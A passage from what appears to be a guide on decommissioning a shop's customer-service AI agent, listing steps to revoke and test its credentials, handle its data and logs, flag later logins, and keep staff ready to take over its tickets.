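3. Cancel every credential, including keys shared with the scheduling company and tokens issued to sub-agents.
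4. Try each credential to confirm that it no longer works.
5. Delete the agent's notes and ask suppliers to delete customers' data, but keep the logs for as long as the law or an open dispute requires.
6. Mark the agent as retired in the inventory, and set an alarm for any later attempt to log in as the agent.

A team that only switches off the agent's software may leave its payment credential working. Anyone who later found the credential could issue refunds, and employees might not be watching because they thought the agent was gone. A login attempt after retirement means someone has either forgotten to switch off a copy of the agent or stolen its identity. If the shop replaces the agent, the new one should get its own credentials so it doesn't inherit access that nobody has reviewed.

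The shop should also keep enough trained staff to take over the agent's tickets. Otherwise, retiring the agent would leave customers waiting, and employees may hesitate to switch it off during an incident.
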